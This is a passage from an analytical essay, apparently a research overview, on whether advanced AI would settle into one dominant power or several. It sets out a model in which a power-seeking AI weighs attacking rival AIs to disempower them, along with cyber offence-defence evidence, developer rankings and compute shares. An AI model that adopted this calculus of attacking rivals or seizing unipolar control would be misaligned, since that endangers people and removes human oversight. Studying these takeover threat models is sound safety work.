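where each word stands for how much the AI values that outcome. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which attacking is worthwhile:

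p > (no attack − failure) / (victory − failure)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, not attacking 60 and a failed attack 0. The AI then attacks if its chance of success is above 0.6. If a failed attack is worth 50 because the rival can't do much in return, the threshold falls to (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.2. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

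Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than the other two outcomes, because a surviving rival could obstruct or overtake it. They think not attacking would probably be somewhat better than failing, since a failed attack wastes resources and could end the leader's trade with the rival. If victory is worth 100, not attacking 30 and failure 25, the threshold is only about 0.07. But if the rival could retaliate with something as destructive as nuclear weapons, failure might be worth −200, and the threshold would be about 0.77.

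The follower's choice is even simpler, because disempowerment is about equally bad whether or not it tried to defend itself. Suppose it values being left alone at 100 and disempowerment at 0, building a defence reduces its payoff by 2, and there is a 50% chance that the leader attacks. If the defence has a probability q of being finished in time, it adds 0.5 × q × 100 to the follower's expected payoff. This is more than 2 when q is above 4%, so the follower should then defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect leaders to attack and followers to defend in almost every case, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

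On this view, letting the AIs swap roles changes little. The follower could attack too, but it would have to catch up and finish its attack before the leader completed a defence. It would also be unprotected if the leader attacked first. The leader could defend, but if a failed attack would do it little harm, it loses almost nothing by attacking instead.

### More rivals and doubts about who leads

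A leader with several rivals has to defeat all of them to produce a unipolar outcome. If it has four rivals and a 0.9 chance of beating each, its chance of beating all four is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, provided the results are independent. With five rivals the chance is 0.59. An AI that attacks only if its chance of success is at least 0.6 would therefore attack four rivals but not five.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all four rivals run similar software, they might share a single weakness, and the chance of beating them all could be close to 0.9. It could also be well below 0.66 if the first attack warned the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the attacker would have to divide its resources among its targets, slowing each attack, and that a failed attack might lead to sanctions from more parties.

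A failed attempt could still remove most of the powers. In the example with four rivals, there is a 34% chance that at least one survives, but in about 85% of those cases only one does. The outcome in those cases would still be multipolar, but with two powers instead of five.

Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attack, according to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. Suppose an AI would have a 0.92 chance of success as the leader and no chance as the follower. If it thinks it is equally likely to be either, its chance of success is only 0.46, too low to attack if the threshold is 0.6. It also has to allow for the possibility that a rival is already preparing to attack, which makes defence more valuable.

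However, this worry favours defence only if a defence could be ready in time. If the lag is six months and an attack takes four, an AI that is behind will be disempowered before it finishes takeoff, provided the leader attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it leads can then affect the outcome only if it is ahead, in which case attacking may be its best option. Doubt about who leads therefore won't necessarily produce caution if defence is too slow.

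### Is attack faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence will probably take longer than attack, and that the lag between rivals will probably be longer than an attack. Either would be enough for a unipolar outcome. They say less about the lag, noting only that many competing projects would shorten it and that sudden jumps in ability could lengthen it. Rivals have historically been months to years apart, which supports the claim about the lag if an attack takes only weeks.

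Their argument about attack and defence comes from computer security. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. They have only a 10% chance of finding the same flaw, so the attacker usually gets in. But if both have the resources to find all ten, the defender can repair them all and keep the attacker out. More investment on both sides can therefore shift the advantage from attack to defence.

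The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the concept to Robert Jervis's 1978 work on when states are likely to fight. If technology helps defenders more than attackers, states have less reason to attack. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in computer security, though experts disagree.

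The balance between attack and defence also depends on what we measure. Lohn points out that this could be how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how easily a weak state can threaten a strong one. He doubts that a single definition is possible and asks instead how AI will change the current situation. After reviewing nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, he concludes that there is no single answer. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose their target and timing, but defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens inside them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) also finds that neither side is bound to gain overall, and that decisions about how to develop and deploy AI can influence the result.

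Attackers may still gain in the short term. One reason, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), is that attacks used to need scarce, skilled people at almost every stage. Earlier research cited in the paper found that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an American expert consultation, adds that defensive work is harder to speed up, because defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install repairs without breaking anything that people depend on. The consultation also says that AI may help defenders more over the longer term, given sustained investment.

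Events in 2026 show how quickly attackers can now move:

- Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an automated campaign against users of a print-management program. The attacker went from starting work to the first successful break-in in under four hours, and eventually reached at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.
- In November, Google reported the first case its researchers had seen of attackers using AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.
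- The median time that organisations took to finish installing repairs rose from 32 to 43 days, according to an annual industry report that The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites.

But finding a way in is only part of an attack. In the print-management campaign, the attacker gained the highest level of access at just 12 organisations. The security company Ensign tested ten leading AI models, and all broke into its system, but at least half struggled with the later stages. Another security company, Horizon3, found that AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports both results. Developers may be able to train their models to avoid decoys.

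Defenders are using AI too, and the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that they have at least a temporary advantage. It cites an Anthropic project that gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised model, which found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. A Google report found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. Repairs remain the slow step. One study found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws hackers were known to be exploiting.

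For ordinary organisations, attack often seems faster than defence. This is only weak evidence about a contest between two advanced AIs. Much of the 43-day delay comes from people scheduling and testing repairs, and an AI that protects its own systems might need only hours. More importantly, an attack in the model must permanently disempower a rival. Breaking into some of its servers wouldn't be enough if it had backups in several countries and a government willing to protect them.

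### How to make a multipolar outcome more likely

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several AIs would be safer for people than one, so they look for ways to prevent a single winner. They suggest changing the times in the model, what the AIs believe, or what the AIs have to gain:

- Developers could give defence a head start by finding and repairing flaws in their systems before takeoff, perhaps with automatic tools.
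- Limiting the AIs' resources would slow both attack and defence. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by a day. If scarcity makes attack and defence 50% slower, the attack takes 150 days, while lag and defence together take 126, so the follower survives.
- More projects would probably mean shorter lags and more rivals to defeat.
- Greater variety among AIs would make it harder to defeat them all with the same attack.
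- Hiding information would leave each AI less certain of its rivals' abilities and of its own position.
- Victory would be less attractive to an AI that cares mainly about the near future, or whose goals are easy to satisfy. If victory is worth 75 instead of 100, with no attack at 60 and failure at 0, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8.
- Failure would be more costly if the AIs depended on trade with each other.

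They expect changing the AIs' beliefs and goals to be easier than changing the times directly. But this may also be hard, because giving an AI chosen goals is much of what alignment research is still trying to achieve. A developer that could reliably make an AI satisfied with a modest share of power would already have solved a large part of the safety problem.

The proposal to limit resources works only if the lag stays the same. If scarcity slowed the follower's development, the lag could also grow by 50%, to 76.5 days. Lag and defence together would then take 151.5 days, and the leader would win again.

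Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that having more projects could backfire, because it would be harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all, or to detect and disable dangerous systems. Greater variety might also mean that a method for aligning one AI wouldn't work on another. They are more confident about making failure worse for AIs and keeping them uncertain of their position than about adding projects.

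Shorter lags could make a single winner less likely, but they could also encourage states to develop superintelligence hastily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how states choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing, and finds that when two states are almost level, the typical stable outcome is a race. This suggests a risk that arises before the AIs exist, although the model covers only states' development policies, not attacks between AIs.

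### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model rules out bargaining, although both AIs could gain by avoiding a damaging conflict. Suppose the follower offers concessions that raise the value of peace to the leader from 60 to 95, with victory still at 100 and failure at 0. The leader would then prefer attacking only if its chance of success were above 95%, so a leader with a 92% chance would accept the deal.

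However, the leader could take the concessions and attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this would usually prevent a bargain, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects similar commitment problems between people and AI, along with failures to judge the other side's strength. A multipolar outcome would be more likely than the model predicts if the AIs could make binding promises, or if continued trade were worth more than victory.

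Bargaining would also change the value of secrecy. Rivals who can make deals often avoid war by learning how strong the other side is, so a side that hides its strength to prevent an attack could instead cause one.

Another assumption is that the AIs meet only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that the first encounter will probably decide the outcome, since a completed defence stops all later attacks. Real defences aren't permanent, because software and methods of attack keep changing. If there were a 5% chance each year that one AI defeated all the others, the chance that several powers remained after 50 years would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But repeated encounters would also let AIs punish aggression and build reputations, which might keep the yearly risk very low.

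It is unrealistic to treat the outcome as certain, because a half-finished defence might save some of the follower's data centres and a finished one might have a gap. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that an AI's success in seeking power depends on the opposition it faces as well as its own capability. Opponents with advanced AI of their own would be much harder to defeat than the institutions of 2021.

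The model's probabilities are all conditional on the existence of at least one strategic, power-seeking AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AIs would seek power and say it holds only under certain assumptions. If we thought such an AI had a 30% chance of existing, a conditional probability of 0.92 for a unipolar outcome by this route would become an overall probability of about 0.28. A government that controlled the leading AI might also attack its rivals, but the calculation would then have to use the government's values, including its fear of retaliation and any moral objections.

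The model also leaves out human forces, which could matter even in a contest between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't recommend using it for a conflict between an AI and humanity, because disempowering humanity would probably require something more like a conventional war. But if an army guards a rival AI's data centres, defeating that AI might require a conventional war too. Attack time would then depend on factories, weapons and troops as well as how quickly the leader could find a flaw in its rival's software.

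## Does today's AI industry point to one leader or several?

The AI industry has several leading companies but only one leading country, the United States. No company has stayed clearly ahead for long. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on one major index, and Google was close behind them on another. All three companies are American, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

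### How close are the leading developers?

The research organisation Epoch AI has scored models going back to 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

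The contest was less open than these figures suggest. In eight of the 17 changes, a newer OpenAI model replaced an older one in first place, according to scores and release dates published by Epoch AI. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period, and only Anthropic and Google took it from OpenAI.

The lead has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to the website Globaia. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led for most of the summer, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed it in early September. By late October, Astra was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 on 9 November, according to a later issue by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score later in the month, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter.

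A second index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, also changed leaders in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that GPT-6.2 Astra took second place about a week later, ahead of Carbon at 60.

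Other developers are further back. The table shows each developer's best ECI score on 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 |
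| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 8.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 |

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress and eight points about seven. These scores are uncertain by several points, but two Chinese companies were probably ahead of Google, Meta and xAI that summer. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the top, and Carbon soon led the other index. A rich company can apparently recover from an eight-point gap within a few months.

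### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between countries is closely related to the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, shows open models lagging closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The list has no later estimate for general ability.

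Estimates for computer security are more recent. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap for earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months. A second Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also matched older closed systems in these tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap grew.

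A model can be only a few months behind the leaders and still be much weaker if the leaders have just made a large jump. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time scored 60, while GLM-5.2 scored 51.

Public tests may also make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of four months might be closer to eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

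Small gaps between models appear in some demanding tests. In November the evaluation company Vals tested models on breaking into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved customers, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 or $3 each, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

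### Who has the computing power?

Computing power is much more concentrated than ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* cites a similar split in AI supercomputer performance, with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

The computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows equally fast, the United States' sevenfold advantage equals a little over two years of growth, because 2.5² is 6.25. China would then have roughly the computing power that the United States had in late 2024, yet its best models are only months behind. Chinese developers must therefore be getting more out of each chip, learning from the leaders, or using chips that these figures don't include.

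American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but some chips still reach China illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That is small compared with the $600–700 billion that the five largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, but the chips would matter more to a country with far fewer of them.

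Export controls could lead to fewer AI powers or more. In the short term, they make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up, especially since China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. In the long term, they give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot interrupt. Rohozinski argues that each time the controls tighten, Chinese models also become more attractive to countries that worry about losing access to American ones.

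A country with the same model as its rival but a seventh of the computing power can run only about a seventh as many copies. If a conflict or a research programme depends on how many copies can work at once, two countries whose models score equally on the ECI could still be very unevenly matched.

Companies also depend on one another for chips. Anthropic recently arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, according to Zvi's *AI #192*. Google designs TPUs, so a leading developer relies partly on a direct competitor for its hardware.

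### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. AI has a similar cost structure. Suppose a model costs F to train and each answer costs c to produce. One company that supplies all Q answers pays

F + cQ

but two companies that each train a model pay 2F + cQ between them. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who study the economics of AI, have argued on grounds like these that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

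Naam (2026), who worked at Microsoft for 13 years, disagrees in the interview *Plural AI*, where he compares language models with operating systems. People choose an operating system partly because it runs the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most users, so the leader attracts even more users and programs. But a language model is about as useful to one customer whether it has a million other users or a hundred million. Naam also thinks the cost of switching between models can stay near zero, since a customer can send the same request to a different company.

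These arguments are compatible because Korinek and Vipra describe production costs, while Naam describes what keeps customers with a provider. Production could be cheapest with a single firm even if no firm can drive out the others.

The earlier model of n identical AI companies shows how many the market could support. Each company earns

((a − c) / (n + 1))²

before it pays for training. With a = 100 and c = 10, each of five companies earns 225 and each of six earns 165. If training costs 200, there is room for five. If the cost of training rises to 800, there is room for only two, which would earn 900 each. But if the number of customers also quadruples, so do the earnings, and five companies can survive again. The number of developers therefore depends on whether revenue keeps up with the cost of training.

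Followers may also be able to train their models with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about one eleventh of the roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments that came before the final training run, but a gap this large still suggests that a follower needs much less computing than the leader to reach a similar score.

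Prices also fall quickly. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis index as GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. A company that stops improving its model soon has little it can sell at a high price.

The evidence therefore supports Naam's view of the current market. The frequent changes of lead, Google's recovery and the low cost of following the leader are hard to reconcile with a monopoly already forming. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic more than $65 billion a year.

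His case is weaker as a prediction. Switching would become expensive if an AI agent spent years learning how a company works and could not pass that knowledge to another provider's agent. Competition among models also doesn't guarantee competition in the chips they run on. Most importantly, customers can switch only between models that are for sale, and a company that could automate its own research might earn more by keeping its best model to itself.

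### Why public rankings can mislead

Which company leads depends on what a test measures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke the September ECI scores down by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that two months later GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but again did badly at software engineering. A developer that wants to automate AI research might care more about that weakness than about the model's overall rank.

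High scores don't always mean good performance on ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Rankings mostly cover models that companies have chosen to show, which is a greater problem for questions about polarity. Google released Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public two weeks later. It then announced Carbon, which topped the Artificial Analysis index before the public could use it. OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra and now offers a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

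Anthropic sells its latest model in two versions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2, the public version, has strong safeguards. Organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is for fields such as security and biomedical research. Anyone who judges Anthropic's abilities in these fields by Fable will underestimate them.

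If companies finish models some time before they release them, the true gap between two developers is

visible gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released four months earlier. If the leader had held its model back for five months and the follower for only one, the true gap is eight months. If both had waited equally long, the true gap would be four months. Open-weight developers often compete by publishing quickly, so they probably wait less than a company worried about misuse. This suggests the leaders' true advantage is larger than the rankings show, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

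### How does a lead spread to rivals?

Trailing developers learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored about four ECI points higher. DeepSeek also published its method, which other developers could copy.

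Researchers who join a rival bring knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed, and this can save their new employer months of work. But talented researchers also need computers. Canada has about 10% of the world's top AI researchers, by Rohozinski's account, yet ranks only about twenty-third in AI infrastructure and has no company among the leading developers.

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, which is known as distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and fine-tunes its own to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers. The leading developers forbid distillation but can't easily prevent it, since the questions may look like those of ordinary customers. In October, Zvi's newsletter mentioned massive fraudulent distillation and a flaw that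 OpenAI had fixed in the interface that other companies' programs use to access its models.

Followers can't distill the leader's best model if the leader doesn't sell access to it. Restricting access can lengthen the lead by hiding how large it is and by cutting followers off from one of their cheapest sources of training data.

AI ability spreads furthest when developers release their models' weights. Researchers in Montreal further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 20 African languages. Attackers can adapt open models just as freely. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

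Several governments are paying for models of their own. Switzerland released Apertus, an open model trained on its national supercomputer, in September 2025. France announced €109 billion of AI investment that year, and India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also have national programmes. Rohozinski thinks countries that only rent AI from abroad will depend on its owners, who could raise the price or cut off access.

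Most of these efforts spread the use of AI without creating new powers. A country that runs a downloaded model cannot have its access cut off, but it still depends on foreign developers for the next version and usually on foreign chips. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the countries that build on them would soon fall behind. A national programme would create a new power only if it could keep its models competitive and defend them without outside help.

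### What would today's gaps mean in a takeoff?

The Lag-Attack-Defense model roughly illustrates why these gaps matter. Suppose the leading American AI is one month ahead of its closest American rival and seven months ahead of its closest Chinese one, and that an attack takes three months to prepare and a defence takes one. The American rival would have its defence ready after two months and the Chinese rival after eight, so the leader's attack would come in time only against the Chinese rival. Two powers would survive, or only one if the American government could command both companies.

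Armies and nuclear weapons could still protect the Chinese AI, but the example shows why close competition between companies isn't enough to predict a balance between states. The smallest gaps today are between companies in the same country, and the gap between countries is several times larger.

A lead of a few months can also matter more than an index shows. In December 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in every run it completed, and so did GPT-6.2 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a developer eight weeks behind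 would have had a model that always failed at a task the leader's model could do reliably.

Although the rankings can show that several companies are in contention now, they can't show that several powers would remain after a takeoff. They record gaps during a period of fairly steady growth, and the same seven-month gap could matter far more if growth accelerated. They also don't measure whether a developer could protect its data centres or stop its government from taking them over.

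There seems to be no widely cited survey or forecasting question directly about whether the outcome will be unipolar or multipolar. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually but gives no date, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 0.92 is only an illustration. Naam's essay *Two AI futures to choose from* is mainly about which future would be safer.

A useful forecast of whether AI will have one leader or several needs a date and a test. For example, it could estimate the chance that, ten years after AI can do all of AI research, at least two parties with different aims could each survive an attack by the other. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, or which company will have the best model next year, don't address this question.

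## Would several populations stay separate?

Several AI powers could become one in four ways. One power could conquer the rest, or grow until the rest no longer mattered. The powers could also agree to merge, or their aims could become so alike that nothing divided them.

Powers do disappear. The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, cite the historian Arnold Toynbee on Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. But no single city ended up with all of Italy.

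The Lag-Attack-Defense model covers conquest, in which the leader strikes before its rivals can protect themselves. If no such strike succeeds, the other three routes are still possible.

### Could one power outgrow the others?

A power can come to dominate without attacking anyone. Suppose a leader has 30% of all AI capability and doubles it every year, while its rivals have the other 70% and double theirs every 18 months. The two sides are level after t years, when

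0.3 × 2^t = 0.7 × 2^(t / 1.5)

This gives t = 3 × log₂(0.7 / 0.3), or about 3.7 years. From then on the leader has more capability than all its rivals combined, and after ten years it has 81% of the total. The rivals can prevent this only by acting first, and their lead shrinks as they wait. Their combined capability is almost twice the leader's after one year, but only 1.17 times the leader's after three.

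The example assumes that the leader grows faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers a reason it might. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones, so the largest economy's lead keeps growing. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much, as the essay acknowledges.

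Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and everyone else traded with each other, the other 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest in this way. Forethought thinks it is plausible that one could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

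No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would hurt itself too. In one of the essay's examples, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AIs' services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that those companies badly wanted to make.

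A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that copying would become much harder once AIs did the research, since no human employees would know the secrets. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is convincing for research secrets but less so for products, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, and a leader that refuses to sell robots gives up the income.

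A company would have even less time. A Forethought essay imagines one that controls the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines that can build more of themselves. If the machines doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than the rest of the world's wealth of roughly $400 trillion. Forethought doubts that machines would double this quickly soon after AGI, though a later note in the essay says this is more plausible after a rapid improvement in AI software.

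### Would the rivals unite in time?

Millidge expects other AIs to stop a fast-growing leader, partly because of what happens in strategy games such as Civilization, in which players build rival empires. Against the computer, a player who gets ahead usually keeps pulling further ahead, because more land means more people, more science and more soldiers, who can take more land. Human opponents anticipate this and form an alliance against the leader. Players switch sides many times, but they tend to settle into two camps of almost equal strength. Millidge therefore thinks that if no AI gains a decisive advantage early on, a fairly stable oligopoly is likely, even if the leader could beat any other AI one on one.

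But players can talk to each other instantly, and most of them care only about winning. Millidge concedes that real empires communicated slowly and had other goals, and he thinks coalitions became the main obstacle to conquest only around the 17th and 18th centuries. AIs could talk as quickly as players do, but we don't know whether they would care as much about relative power. An AI whose only goal was to run its own data centres undisturbed might join the coalition too late.

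It is also hard to organise a coalition against a power that has broken no rules. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, written late in the Cold War, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz observes that a skilful rising power tries to gain an advantage without frightening the others into uniting. Before both world wars, Germany's leaders hoped that no united opposition would form. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds that ideology and old enmities between potential allies can weaken balancing, and outright military superiority can end it.

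A partial coalition may have very little time before the leader overtakes it. In the example above, if rivals with half of the 70% stay neutral, the other half falls behind the leader after eight months instead of 3.7 years. The leader could also recruit a rival with 21%, which would immediately give the two of them a majority.

That rival would have some reason to refuse. Forethought points out that if 51 of 100 equal parties band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. So anyone who joins the winning side might be outgrown later. A shared ideology could ease this fear, as could binding commitments, if the parties can make them.

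### Are two powers more stable than many?

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether two great powers or several are more likely to keep the peace. Waltz argues for two, because each then knows exactly who threatens it and responds quickly to any change. The main danger is overreaction, which he thinks costs money and may lead to limited wars. With several powers, the main danger is miscalculation, which he considers worse because it can lead to a major war.

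Allies of similar strength can also drag each other into war. Waltz argues that Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it would otherwise have been alone. The United States could oppose Britain and France over Suez in 1956 because its security didn't depend on them.

Deutsch and Singer favour many powers. When there are several, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so lasting hostility is less likely. Each power also has to divide its attention among its rivals. With n powers, each rival gets an average of 1 / (n − 1) of that attention, which is all of it when there are two powers and a quarter when there are five. That leaves less attention for an arms race with any one rival. Waltz replies that divided attention leads to miscalculation.

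Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, suggests that both sides are partly right because they mean different things by "bipolar". He separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances, and compares both with the wars of 1816 to 1965. Wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states. In the twentieth century, but not the nineteenth, war was more common when states had formed two tight blocs. These are correlations from a small number of great powers, so they are only modest evidence. Still, they make Millidge's forecast more worrying, because several powers in two hostile camps would combine the conditions that Wayman associates with large wars and with frequent ones, as he says Europe did during the Second World War.

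The argument about attention probably applies least well to AIs. An AI can run a thousand more copies to watch a new rival, so its attention is limited by computing power rather than by a few leaders' time. This weakens both Deutsch and Singer's hope that distracted powers won't race each other and Waltz's fear that they will overlook a threat.

Waltz (2000) also argues that competition among many powers is more complicated because they are uncertain about one another's strength. AI populations could reduce this uncertainty by inspecting each other's chips and software. But an AI that rents twice as many computers can double its workforce in a day, so a month-old inspection might be out of date.

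Waltz's point about allies still applies if AIs need each other's chips, energy or territory. His assumption that every power wants at least to survive is less likely to hold for AIs. An AI might not mind disappearing if its successor had the same aims, so it could accept a merger that most governments would refuse.

Deutsch and Singer explicitly set aside radical changes in weapons, which advanced AI might bring. They also thought that even a balance among many powers would eventually destroy itself, though more slowly than one between two tight blocs. Peace doesn't guarantee that powers stay separate either, since peaceful rivals can merge, and states sometimes go to war to stop one of them from dominating. If there are only two powers, one that falls behind has no third power to help it.

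### Why would rational powers fight?

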